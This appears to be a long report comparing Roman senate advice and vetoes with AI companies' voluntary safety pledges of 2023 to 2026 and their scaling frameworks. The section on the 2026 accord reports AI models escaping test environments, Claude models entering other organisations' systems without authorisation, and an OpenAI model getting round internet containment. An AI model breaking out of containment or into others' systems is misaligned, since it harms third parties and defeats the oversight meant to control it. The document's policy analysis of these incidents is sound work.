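Caesar took the bill to the assembly. His fellow consul, Bibulus, got three tribunes to help him block it and, in Dio's account, declared every remaining day of the year sacred, so that no assembly could lawfully meet. Caesar set a day for the vote anyway. Bibulus pushed through the crowd to speak against the bill, but Caesar's supporters threw him off the platform, and the bill passed. The next day, Vaahtera writes, Bibulus asked the senate to annul the law, without success. The sources disagree on details, partly because several merge this law with a second land law that Caesar passed later in the year. Appian, in *Civil Wars*, says that voters carried hidden daggers and that Caesar never summoned the senate again that year. An editor of Appian notes that Caesar in fact summoned it several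 times, once to make the senators swear to observe his law.

### Opinion, veto or voters

No hostile senate decree led voters to reject any of these eight proposals. The only proposal they voted down was for a war that the senate wanted. Tiberius's opponents evidently did not expect voters to defer to them, since they gave up on persuasion and then, if Plutarch is right, stole the urns. These cases do not refute Devereaux's suggestion about voters, because a proposer who expected to lose would have had little reason to call a vote, but they leave the suggestion resting on inference.

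Tribunes did most of the visible blocking. They stopped the Rhodian war, delayed the citizenship bill, and held up Tiberius until he removed one of them from office. Livy's stories of the early Republic show the same tactic. In his account of the fifth century BC, leading senators say they see no resource except the help of friendly tribunes. In his account of the following century, tribunes surrounded by patricians stopped the bills of their colleagues Licinius and Sextius from even being read. For weeks people thought the bills had failed, until Sextius blocked the elections in return. Livy was writing more than three hundred years after these events and may have borrowed from the politics of his own century, but the stories still suggest what his contemporaries thought a senate would do about a bill it disliked.

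There were ten tribunes, and the senate needed only one to veto a bill. If each tribune had a one-in-five chance of siding with the senators, and they decided independently, there was about an 89 per cent chance that at least one would. Tribunes influenced each other, so the true figure could have been quite different, but a proposer who wanted to be safe from a veto needed all nine colleagues to support him or stay neutral.

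The senate's standing and the tribune's veto were partly linked. Plutarch says Octavius at first held back out of friendship for Tiberius, but the pleas of influential men drove him to oppose the bill. At the decisive moment he stood firm because he was in awe of those men and feared for his reputation with them. He also held public land, which gave him a plainer motive. On Plutarch's account, informal pressure could stop a bill by persuading someone with the legal power to veto it, even when the proposer ignored the pressure.

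Senators could also try to replace a bill with a milder one. When the tribune Gaius Cornelius proposed very severe penalties for bribery in 67 BC, the senate thought they would discourage people from accusing or convicting anyone. Dio says that it told the consuls to draft a modified version as a law. Counting only the bills that passed or failed would miss this kind of influence.

### The bills nobody recorded

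Five of the eight proposals met opposition from the senate or from powerful men in it: those of 232, 218, about 140, 133 and 59 BC. Four of the five became law, a failure rate of 20 per cent among the recorded cases. But suppose that another twenty proposers dropped their bills after a few discouraging conversations, and that no historian heard of them. The failure rate would then be 21 out of 25, or 84 per cent. We cannot tell from the surviving sources which figure is closer to the truth.

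Laelius's bill shows how easily such failures could disappear from the record. We know of it because Plutarch needed an introduction to Tiberius's story, and perhaps because Laelius's nickname needed explaining. For the period of these cases, Livy's continuous narrative survives only for 218 to 167 BC, and even there he had little reason to mention a plan that its author quietly abandoned. The evidence for the years before and after comes mainly from summaries, anecdotes and biographies of famous men.

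Finding more abandoned bills would not settle the question, because the reason for dropping each one would matter too. A proposer might have feared a tribune's veto, noticed that the public disliked his idea, or respected the senators' judgement. Some proposers must also have changed their bills until the senate approved, and those bills would look like easy successes. Tiberius's first draft, with its compensation for the rich, may have been an attempt to win that approval.

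### How much of the claim survives

The claim that proposals usually failed when the senate opposed them is strongest for war and foreign policy between about 218 and 167 BC. Livy treats prior consultation as an unbroken custom, the voters' one known refusal did not last, and the praetor who bypassed the senate failed. The claim is weaker for domestic laws, even in the years when the senate was most respected. Extending the vote in 188 BC did not require the senate's prior opinion, and a tribune with enough popular support could pass a law that most senators hated, as Claudius did. A hostile senate plausibly discouraged many lesser proposals in this period, particularly from men who still wanted its favours. But the evidence does not establish that such proposals usually failed, and a hostile opinion seems to have been effective only when a tribune or a cautious proposer acted on it.

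From 133 BC, the senate's opposition no longer reliably stopped major contested bills. Tiberius showed that an assembly could remove a tribune who blocked a bill, and in 59 BC Caesar ignored three tribunes and his fellow consul. Senators could still delay such a law or withhold money for it, but a proposer with a large enough crowd behind him could now pass it.

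## How senate advice lost its hold and later became law

Romans customarily followed the senate's advice, but in the last century of the Republic, politicians who commanded crowds or armies stopped deferring to the senators, who answered with more drastic decrees. The senate's formal advice, called consulta, became law in the full sense only later, when emperors ruled Rome under a different kind of government.

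### The emergency decree of 121 BC

Gaius Gracchus, the younger brother of Tiberius, had helped pass a law founding a colony at Carthage. In 121 BC his opponents set out to repeal it. Gracchus and the former consul Marcus Fulvius Flaccus led a violent protest, which left a servant named Antyllius dead. Early the next morning the consul Lucius Opimius convened the senate. Plutarch says in *Life of Caius Gracchus, 14* that men carried the body past the senate house by arrangement, and that Opimius knew about it but pretended to be surprised. The senators came out to mourn, went back in, and instructed Opimius to save the city as best he could and put down the tyrants.

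Cicero quotes a shorter version as the senate's own words. Because Opimius had spoken about the republic, the senators decided "that Opimius the consul shall defend the republic". Later versions usually asked the consuls, and sometimes other magistrates, to see that the state came to no harm. Historians call such a decree the *senatus consultum ultimum*, or final decree, after a phrase of Caesar's. The text of 121 BC named no enemy or crime and left the means to the consul. According to Buongiorno (2020), debate on these motions was probably brief and did not alter the magistrate's text, which would mean that Opimius received more or less the advice he had asked for.

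Opimius told the senators to arm themselves and each equestrian, a member of the wealthy class just below them, to bring two armed servants the next morning. He then led soldiers across the city's sacred boundary and attacked Gracchus's followers on the Aventine hill. Gracchus and Flaccus died. Plutarch, in *Life of Caius Gracchus Chapter 18*, calls Opimius the first consul to use a dictator's power and says he put three thousand other citizens to death without trial.

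### Why the consul bore the legal risk

The decree did not change the law. A citizen could appeal to the people against a magistrate who wanted to execute him, and Gracchus had carried a law against condemning a citizen to death without the people's order. Only an assembly could lift those protections, and none had done so. The senators had advised Opimius to use his powers to the full and signalled that they would support him if he was prosecuted. Giving this advice was not a crime, but Opimius might have committed one by killing citizens without trial.

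Sallust, by contrast, wrote in *Catiline's War* 29 that the decree gave a consul supreme power to raise an army, wage war and coerce citizens, none of which he could otherwise do without the people's order. Modern historians generally reject this, because the senate had no such power to give. But Sallust had been a politician in the late Republic, so his account suggests that some Romans of his day no longer distinguished the senate's support from legal authority.

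The tribune Quintus Decius prosecuted Opimius before the people in 120 BC. The charge, according to *Livy, Periochae 61-65*, was that he had jailed citizens without trial. Opimius argued that he had acted under the senate's decree and for public safety, and the people acquitted him. His defence was strongest for the men who had fought on the Aventine, since he could argue that armed rebels had given up their rights as citizens, and much weaker for those he arrested afterwards. The acquittal encouraged later consuls to rely on the decree, but it did not prevent further prosecutions.

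In 100 BC the senate passed a similar decree against the tribune Saturninus and the praetor Glaucia. Cicero, in *Pro C. Rabirio Perduellionis Reo Ad Quirites*, reports that the senators told the consuls, Gaius Marius and Lucius Valerius, to use the tribunes and praetors as they thought fit. The consuls called on all of them except the two they were fighting. Citizens usually relied on tribunes for protection against a consul, so enlisting the other nine also removed an obstacle. Saturninus and Glaucia surrendered, and a mob killed them. In 63 BC, prosecutors twice brought Gaius Rabirius, one of Marius's lieutenants, to trial over the affair. Cicero, then consul, argued in the same speech that a man who obeyed the consuls and the senate deserved praise, not punishment. Rabirius came close to conviction before an interruption ended the proceedings.

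Cicero soon needed that argument himself. In the same year the senate passed the decree against Catiline, a defeated candidate for the consulship who was plotting to seize power. Cicero did not act on it at once. In his first speech against Catiline, *In Catilinam*, he accused himself and his fellow consul of failing in their duty, and recalled that Opimius had acted before a single night had passed. Even with the senate's strongest decree, a consul could hesitate, because he made the decision and was responsible for its consequences. Later Cicero, with the senate's backing, had several captured conspirators executed without trial. The precedent of Opimius gave him a weaker defence for this, because they were prisoners rather than men in arms.

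Two tribunes attacked Cicero immediately. The senators voted him immunity and threatened to declare anyone who prosecuted him a public enemy. That protected him until 58 BC, when the tribune Publius Clodius carried a law exiling anyone who had put citizens to death without trial, and Cicero left Rome. Only the people could make a magistrate safe, whatever support the senate offered, and Cicero also needed an assembly to bring him back. In *Pro Sestio* (translated 1958), he complains that his enemies used delay and trickery to hold up the senate's resolution until a bill to recall him came before the assembly on 23 January 57 BC.

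### A general with an army

The senators passed the emergency decree in 121, 100 and 77 BC, possibly in 83, and then six times between 63 and 47 BC. The more frequent use is a sign that their ordinary advice had stopped working, although the decree still had some effect on men who needed political careers. In 62 BC, when Caesar and the tribune Metellus Nepos tried to force through a bill giving Pompey a command, the senators used the decree against them. Both men backed down, and both later became consul.

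In January 49 BC the senators passed the decree against Caesar. Tribunes friendly to him vetoed it, and the majority ignored the veto. Days later he crossed the Rubicon, the river at the edge of his province, and began a civil war. Caesar accepted that the senate could pass such decrees. He objected that no violence in the city justified this one and that it had driven out the tribunes, although Cicero reported that nobody had forced them to leave. Earlier magistrates had needed the senate's goodwill, but Caesar could use his army to take what the senate used to grant.

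His heir Octavian also defied the senate in 43 BC, marching on Rome when it refused him the consulship. The senators directed the urban praetor to defend the city, but their remaining troops soon went over to Octavian. In 40 BC, Octavian induced the senate to pass the last recorded emergency decree, against one of his own generals, Salvidienus Rufus.

### When decrees gained the force of law

Nearly two centuries after Octavian became the emperor Augustus in 27 BC, the jurist Gaius defined a consultum as "a command and ordinance of the senate" with the force of a statute, though he added that people had once disputed this. His definition, in section 1.4 of his textbook (*Excerpt from Gaius' Institutes of Roman Law*), is the clearest ancient statement that the senate's advice had become law.

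Gaius mentions no law that brought the change about, and historians know of none. The omission stands out because he does give a legal basis for two neighbouring items on his list. Resolutions of the plebs bound all citizens because the Hortensian law said so, and an emperor's orders had the force of law because a statute gave the emperor his power. The Romans had therefore made the plebs' decisions binding by statute, but they apparently never did the same for the senate. The jurist Pomponius likewise writes that a consultum rests on the senate's action alone, "without any statute", in *The Digest or Pandects* (Scott, 1932), a translation of the emperor Justinian's sixth-century collection of legal writings.

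Nobody knows when the dispute ended. Richard Talbert's study of the imperial senate gives dates ranging from the start of the empire, when an emperor may simply have upheld whatever his senate decreed, to the reign of Hadrian (AD 117–138). A reviewer in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, discussing a volume on how jurists used consulta, finds no trace of the argument apart from Gaius's remark and thinks that Gaius was recognising a long-standing practice. Labeo, a jurist of Augustus's time, had already commented on the wording of the Silanian decree, about the torture of slaves whose master had been murdered, just as he would have commented on an assembly's law. (The reviewer dates the decree to 10 BC, others to AD 10.) A lawyer would have had less reason to analyse the exact words of mere advice, though Labeo's commentary does not prove that judges had to apply the decree.

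As the senate's decrees gained legal force, senators lost control over their contents. They often received a finished draft instead of a magistrate's question to debate, and they seldom examined the draft closely. By the second century AD, one senator would usually speak at length in favour of the emperor's proposal, perhaps suggesting improvements, and the others would then approve it. Tribunes still had a veto but rarely, if ever, used it. The historian Fergus Millar notes that jurists might cite either the senate's decree or, increasingly, the emperor's speech to the senate as the source of the law. The last legislative proposal that historians can confidently trace to the senate dates from AD 206.

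### The decree on loans to sons

The Macedonian decree, from the reign of Vespasian (AD 69–79), is an example of a consultum that worked as private law. A Roman son of any age stayed in his father's legal power until the father died, and with few exceptions he owned nothing before then. Moneylenders lent to such sons because they expected them to inherit. In the decree's preamble, the senators blamed debt for the crimes of a man named Macedo, who, on the usual reading, murdered his father to inherit sooner. They therefore decreed that "no action or claim shall be granted" to anyone who lent money to a son in his father's power, even after the father's death.

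The decree was still worded like republican advice. The praetor decided which lawsuits could go ahead, and the senators were telling him how to use that discretion. But the decree worked against the lender, who had never asked for the senate's opinion. If he sued, the praetor could refuse the case, or the son could plead the decree as a defence.

Jurists then interpreted the text as they would a statute. Ulpian, who preserved its wording, held that it covered only loans of money. Someone who sold goods to a son on credit could still sue, unless the sale was a disguised loan. Lending grain, wine or oil for the son to sell also counted as evasion. The decree did not apply if the father had consented, if the borrower was generally believed to be independent, or if the loan was a modest sum for a student away from home. It did cover daughters, and even a consul could plead it if his father was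 still alive. The debt did not disappear entirely, since a son who repaid it once he was independent could not get the money back.

The decree may have done little to stop such loans, but its legal standing was secure, and Justinian's compilers included it in the *Digest* about 450 years later.

### Obedience or the emperor

The lesson of the Roman precedent depends on whether centuries of obedience turned senate advice into law or a new ruler did. For any modern guidance that becomes binding, the same question is whether the people it addressed already treated it as an obligation or someone with the power to compel them adopted the text.

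Some evidence suggests that the senate's advice became law because Romans habitually obeyed it. They apparently passed no law giving it that force, which leaves habit as an obvious explanation, and Roman jurists had a theory of how habit could make law. Julian, in *The Digest or Pandects*, argued that long-standing custom binds people as a law does, because it makes no difference whether they show their will by voting or by their conduct. Pomponius thought that the senate had taken over government when the people became too numerous to assemble, and that Romans then observed whatever it decreed. He dates this far too early, to the Republic, but he evidently saw no break between the old consulta and the new.

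The other evidence is that emperors kept taking proposals to the senate although their own orders already had the force of law. Martin Schermaier, as reported in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, suggests that they did so when a praetor's authority seemed too weak for the interests at stake. If he is right, emperors still found the senate's old standing useful.

The timing supports the case for the ruler. Even in the early second century BC, when magistrates deferred most reliably, a consultum was only advice, as the Popillius affair showed. Consulta became law only after a century in which deference had broken down. Julian's theory also fits the first reading poorly, because he adds that laws can lapse through disuse, and by that reasoning the open defiance of the late Republic should have weakened the senate's claim. Gaius's remark also supports the case for the ruler, since jurists would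 have had little to dispute if custom had already settled the matter. By Gaius's time the emperor also supplied most of the proposals, and Julian held that it was the emperor's role to settle the meaning of new laws.

The timing seems the stronger evidence. Obedience can explain why emperors used the senate to make private law and why jurists accepted the result without a statute, but not why the change came under the emperors instead of two centuries earlier. A decree that judges enforced despite the emperor's opposition would be strong evidence that obedience made the senate's advice binding. Because emperors supplied the proposals, such a case had little chance to arise.

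## AI companies' pledges to governments, 2023 to 2026

Roman consuls asked for the senate's advice, whereas AI companies usually make pledges because officials have asked them to. Most leading frontier developers have signed at least one of the three pledges below. All three were voluntary, so they are a fair test of how closely companies follow a text when only their word and other people's reactions bind them to it.

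| Pledge | Signatories | Main promises | Deadline | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Eight, from safety testing to research on social problems | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework and keep severe risks within its limits | February 2025, for the framework | None |
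| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | None at signing; dates added in December 2026 | None |

### Eight promises without a date

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first pledge to President Biden's administration in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

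The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the pledges. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour, and to use outside experts for some of this work. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, and guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. They would also reward outsiders who reported flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on each major new model. The last two promises were looser. The companies would prioritise research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

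Where the promises mentioned particular models, they covered only models more powerful overall than any then available, so they did not apply to a new model that only matched those of the company's rivals. For the September group, the White House changed this to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

The White House called the pledge "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on much the same issues came into force. But they set no dates, and the government created no way to check whether they complied and no penalty if they didn't.

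### What the companies could show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did the most thorough check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scoring all sixteen companies. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. For instance, the promise on research into harms to society became four indicators, on trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and the protection of children. A company earned a point if it had published enough to show that it met the indicator.

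The researchers used only documents the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical papers and safety policies. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises.

The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent (25 out of 30), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 77 per cent and Microsoft with 73 per cent. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores varied widely between promises.

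| Promise | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92 |
| Public reports on new models | 64 |
| Research on harms to society | 55 |
| Sharing information about risks | 53 |
| Red-teaming | 35 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34 |
| Protecting model weights | 17 or 23 |

The highest of these averages, for the promise to mark AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because the researchers gave the points to the half of the companies that made no audio or image models. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84 per cent. Without this promise, the overall average falls from 53 to about 47 per cent.

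Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give two different averages for this promise because they list Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero but give it full marks in their detailed scores. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies had published no adequate evidence that they protected their weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. Some of the low scorers mostly didn't develop their own models, so they had few weights to protect, and Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking the same of every company.

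All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

### Early and late signatories

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. The first group had a little longer to publish evidence, but both had more than fifteen months. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better.

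Inflection's score supports this reading. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74 per cent, against 41 for the other ten. All six had signed in July 2023. Inflection, the only other July signatory, did not belong to the Forum and scored 37 per cent, below the September average. Its low score despite signing early is what one would expect if the promises mostly described what the large developers were doing or planning anyway. One company is thin evidence, though, and the Forum may also have helped its members to comply, since it publishes technical reports partly for that purpose.

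### What scoring by disclosure cannot see

A company that kept a promise without publishing any evidence scored the same as one that ignored it. The companies had promised to publish only reports on their models, so silence about the other seven promises was not a breach. A company may also have good reason not to disclose how it guards its model weights. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they note that each of the three indicators on weights had been met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

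Scores could also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the same company did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point on protecting children for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. A published policy could earn a point whether or not staff followed it.

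The scores also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything, because Wang and colleagues did not score the companies' conduct before they signed or the conduct of companies that never signed. They recommend that signatories publish a report after six months, partly to show what they now do differently.

Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* found a similar pattern when she asked the seven original companies what they had done in the year since the first signing. Six answered. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less progress on sharing information, reporting to the public and encouraging outsiders to report flaws.

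### Seoul and the one promise with a date

On 21 May 2024, during a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, part of which outsiders could check for themselves. Nine of the companies had already signed the White House pledge: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and Elon Musk's xAI.

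In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA), each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The companies would set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate". Each company also promised to explain how it would stay below its thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme, it would not develop or release the model. The companies could change their approach if they gave their reasons publicly.

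The signatories also affirmed a list of best practices that repeats the White House promises almost item by item. Companies from the United Arab Emirates, France, South Korea and China accepted terms that American companies had first offered to an American president. This is a mild form of hardening, because the wording spread but its legal force stayed the same.

Neither government attached a penalty to the pledges. Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). By then, three of the four developers that had earlier agreed to let the British government test models before release had reportedly not yet done so.

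In February 2025, a few days before the French summit, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported. This brought the number of signatories to twenty. In March, about a month after the deadline, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten came from the original sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose document was a draft. The other two came from Magic and Nvidia. The number of original signatories that had published by the deadline may have been slightly lower than ten.

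METR updated the survey in December 2025 and still counted twelve. The running list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. All three Chinese signatories are among the six, perhaps partly because they had made their promise to two foreign governments with little power over them.

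The count of ten overstates the pledge's effect in some ways. Several companies had begun publishing such frameworks in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, so the pledge did not prompt those. Publishing a framework was also only part of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most of the sixteen had fallen short on at least one component. It named Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks, and Mistral, which had not. Companies have since revised their frameworks, as the pledge's text allowed.

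### The accord of September 2026

In the months before the third pledge, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed accidents in which models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Several developers were calling for slower development.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump hosted a lunch at the White House for the heads of large technology companies. He and six of them signed a page of commitments: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Press reports at the time listed Musk's company as xAI, but the White House's December statement lists it as SpaceX. Trump posted the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term he had ordered federal agencies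 that day to adopt for AI. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, both during training and after release. They should also ensure that the models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor should check again. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure that problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but committed to them regardless.

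Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six signatories already followed several of the practices, and that the existing controls did not always work. An OpenAI model had got round the mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

The companies also helped write the accord. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reports by Semafor and Politico, the idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped gather support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but neither company signed.

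### Who called it "morally binding", and why

Johnson told reporters that the document was a statement of principles, with voluntary commitments that set out expectations. Trump then added that it was "morally binding", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. His reasons were that "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" and that the companies would be policing each other. According to Duball, Trump said he preferred this to government inspection because the models are very complex and hard for an outsider to get into. Trump also compared the document to a constitution and called it "a form of protection", in remarks that Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026) takes from the *Guardian*.

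Trump was claiming roughly what Mommsen claimed for the senate's authority, that it was more than advice and less than a command. But Mommsen was describing advice that was unsafe to ignore. The danger in Trump's first reason is an accident, which could ruin a company that had kept every promise, while a company that skipped its audits would lose nothing if it had no accident. The second reason is closer to the Roman case because it depends on the disapproval of peers. That only works if companies can see one another's conduct, and under the accord the auditors' reports go to each company's own board.

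The phrase is also used in place of legislation. Trump opposes new federal AI rules, Congress was at an impasse, and nobody announced any means of enforcement. When asked about misuse of AI, Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. Duball points out that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers and is therefore the most obvious agency to pursue a broken public promise.

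### Dates and auditors, December 2026

At first the accord had no timetable. On 3 December 2026 the administration's AI task force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, met the six companies and agreed dates. The White House published the list that evening, and Stan (2026) reports it in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance.

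The timetable came nine weeks after the signing, whereas the 2023 promises never got dates. That is some progress towards expected practice, but the dates are still voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The word "internal" also seems to let each company write the minimum it must then meet. Outsiders will easily be able to verify that the companies have hired auditors by New Year's Eve if the companies name the firms, but the quality of the audits will be much harder to judge because the four layers include no promise to publish the results.

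### Adviser, price and exit

A consul belonged to the senate for life, whereas these companies answer to governments that change hands. The officials who collected the 2023 promises, and who were most likely to ask about them, left office in January 2025. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the promises. Companies have more lasting ties with one another, and the high scores of the Frontier Model Forum's members fit the idea that companies' peers influence their compliance. Zuckerberg's draft also has a Roman parallel, since consuls framed the senate's motions. In both cases, compliance may show only what the consuls or companies already intended.

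No company has clearly suffered for breaking or refusing one of these pledges. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories missed the main promise, and the recorded consequences are a place on METR's list and some criticism from The Midas Project. The reports of the 2026 signing describe no penalty for Microsoft or Amazon. Companies do face lawsuits when their models cause harm. OpenAI, for example, is the defendant in a class action over a model's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but that claim rests on a Californian computer-access law and could have been brought without any pledge. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks.

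Only the Seoul pledge could stop a release, and under it the company chooses the threshold, assesses its own model and decides whether its safeguards are enough. Governments have no vote in those decisions. The four layers of the 2026 accord cover how a company supervises a model and do not change who decides whether to build or release it. The companies accepted something like the Roman senate's advice on how officials should do their jobs, but nothing like advice that could defeat a bill.

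The companies that signed the 2023 pledge wrote that regulation would replace it. Instead, two more pledges followed, each with some of the same signatories but different details. The later pledges include more dates and more checks, so the promises are becoming firmer, but a new pledge also lets a company set aside its record on the previous one. Five of the six companies that signed in 2026 had promised in 2023 to red-team their models for a listed set of dangers. Wang and colleagues found evidence that only two of the five, OpenAI and Anthropic, had covered the whole list. The sixth, Musk's company, had not signed the 2023 pledge.

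### 53 per cent against "almost always"

Devereaux judges that Roman magistrates almost always followed the senate's advice, while AI companies could show that they had met about half of their promises. These estimates treat missing evidence in opposite ways. Historians tend to assume that a magistrate obeyed if Livy does not mention a refusal, whereas Wang and colleagues recorded a zero if a company published nothing. The Roman estimate is therefore probably too high and the modern one too low.

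For the second error to hide a true compliance rate of 95 per cent, companies must have quietly met about nine in ten of the indicators for which the researchers found no adequate evidence. That is hard to believe, especially as some promises could not be kept quietly. Companies promised to publish reports on new models, and the average there was 64 per cent. They also promised to publish safety frameworks, and ten of the original sixteen Seoul signatories had done so a month after the deadline. Both figures are about three in five, although they come from different companies and different tasks.

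When the Roman senate wanted fifty warships ready, anyone could count the ships, and the senate controlled the money to pay for them. A pledge to protect children is harder to measure, and AI companies pay for their own red-teaming. Some of the shortfall may therefore reflect unclear or expensive requests more than weak respect for the people who made them.

The modern record also looks worse because every company in these figures volunteered, whereas a consul could not choose which year's business the senate would advise him on. Companies that expected to break the promises could have declined to sign, so those that signed ought to comply more often than consuls did. Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign in 2026, for reasons they have not explained.

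## Companies' own safety frameworks and the state laws built on them

The companies that signed the Seoul pledge promised to publish safety frameworks with limits that each company would choose. Anthropic had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, eight months earlier, in September 2023. By July 2026 it had revised the policy eight times, and those revisions are a good record of what a developer does when its own rule begins to look burdensome. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that require large developers to have a framework.

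### How a threshold works

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic's staff compared what these people could achieve using the model with what they could have achieved using online resources from 2023, assuming they had money and up to a year.

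Staff first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one they had fully tested. If it was, they worked out how an attacker might use it and tested a version without safety training, since an attacker might get around that training. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decided whether the model was safely below the threshold. If they could not make the case that it was, the company had to treat the model as having crossed it.

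Crossing the threshold triggered the protections of ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Before release, red-teaming had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic also had to guard the weights against most thieves, though not governments that singled it out. It expected this security work to take 5 to 10 per cent of its employees.

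OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a close equivalent. A model reaches its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place before it releases such a model. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, meaning it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

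At both companies, executives make the final decision and the board oversees it or hears about it.

The weapons threshold did change Anthropic's behaviour. In May 2025 the company introduced ASL-3 protections, including programs called classifiers that scan users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It did so because it could no longer make a strong case that its models were below the threshold, though it had not established that they had crossed it. Anthropic (2026) later described the cost as reasonable, so this is evidence that a framework can bind a company when the burden is moderate. In the same month, though, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to meet so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a stolen copy was less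 likely to lead to this than a trick for getting past the safeguards.

In its record of the policy's versions (2026), Anthropic has also admitted smaller lapses. During the first year, staff finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The next version of the policy extended the limit to six months because Anthropic thought three months led to rushed testing.

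### From "we will pause" to "strongly consider"

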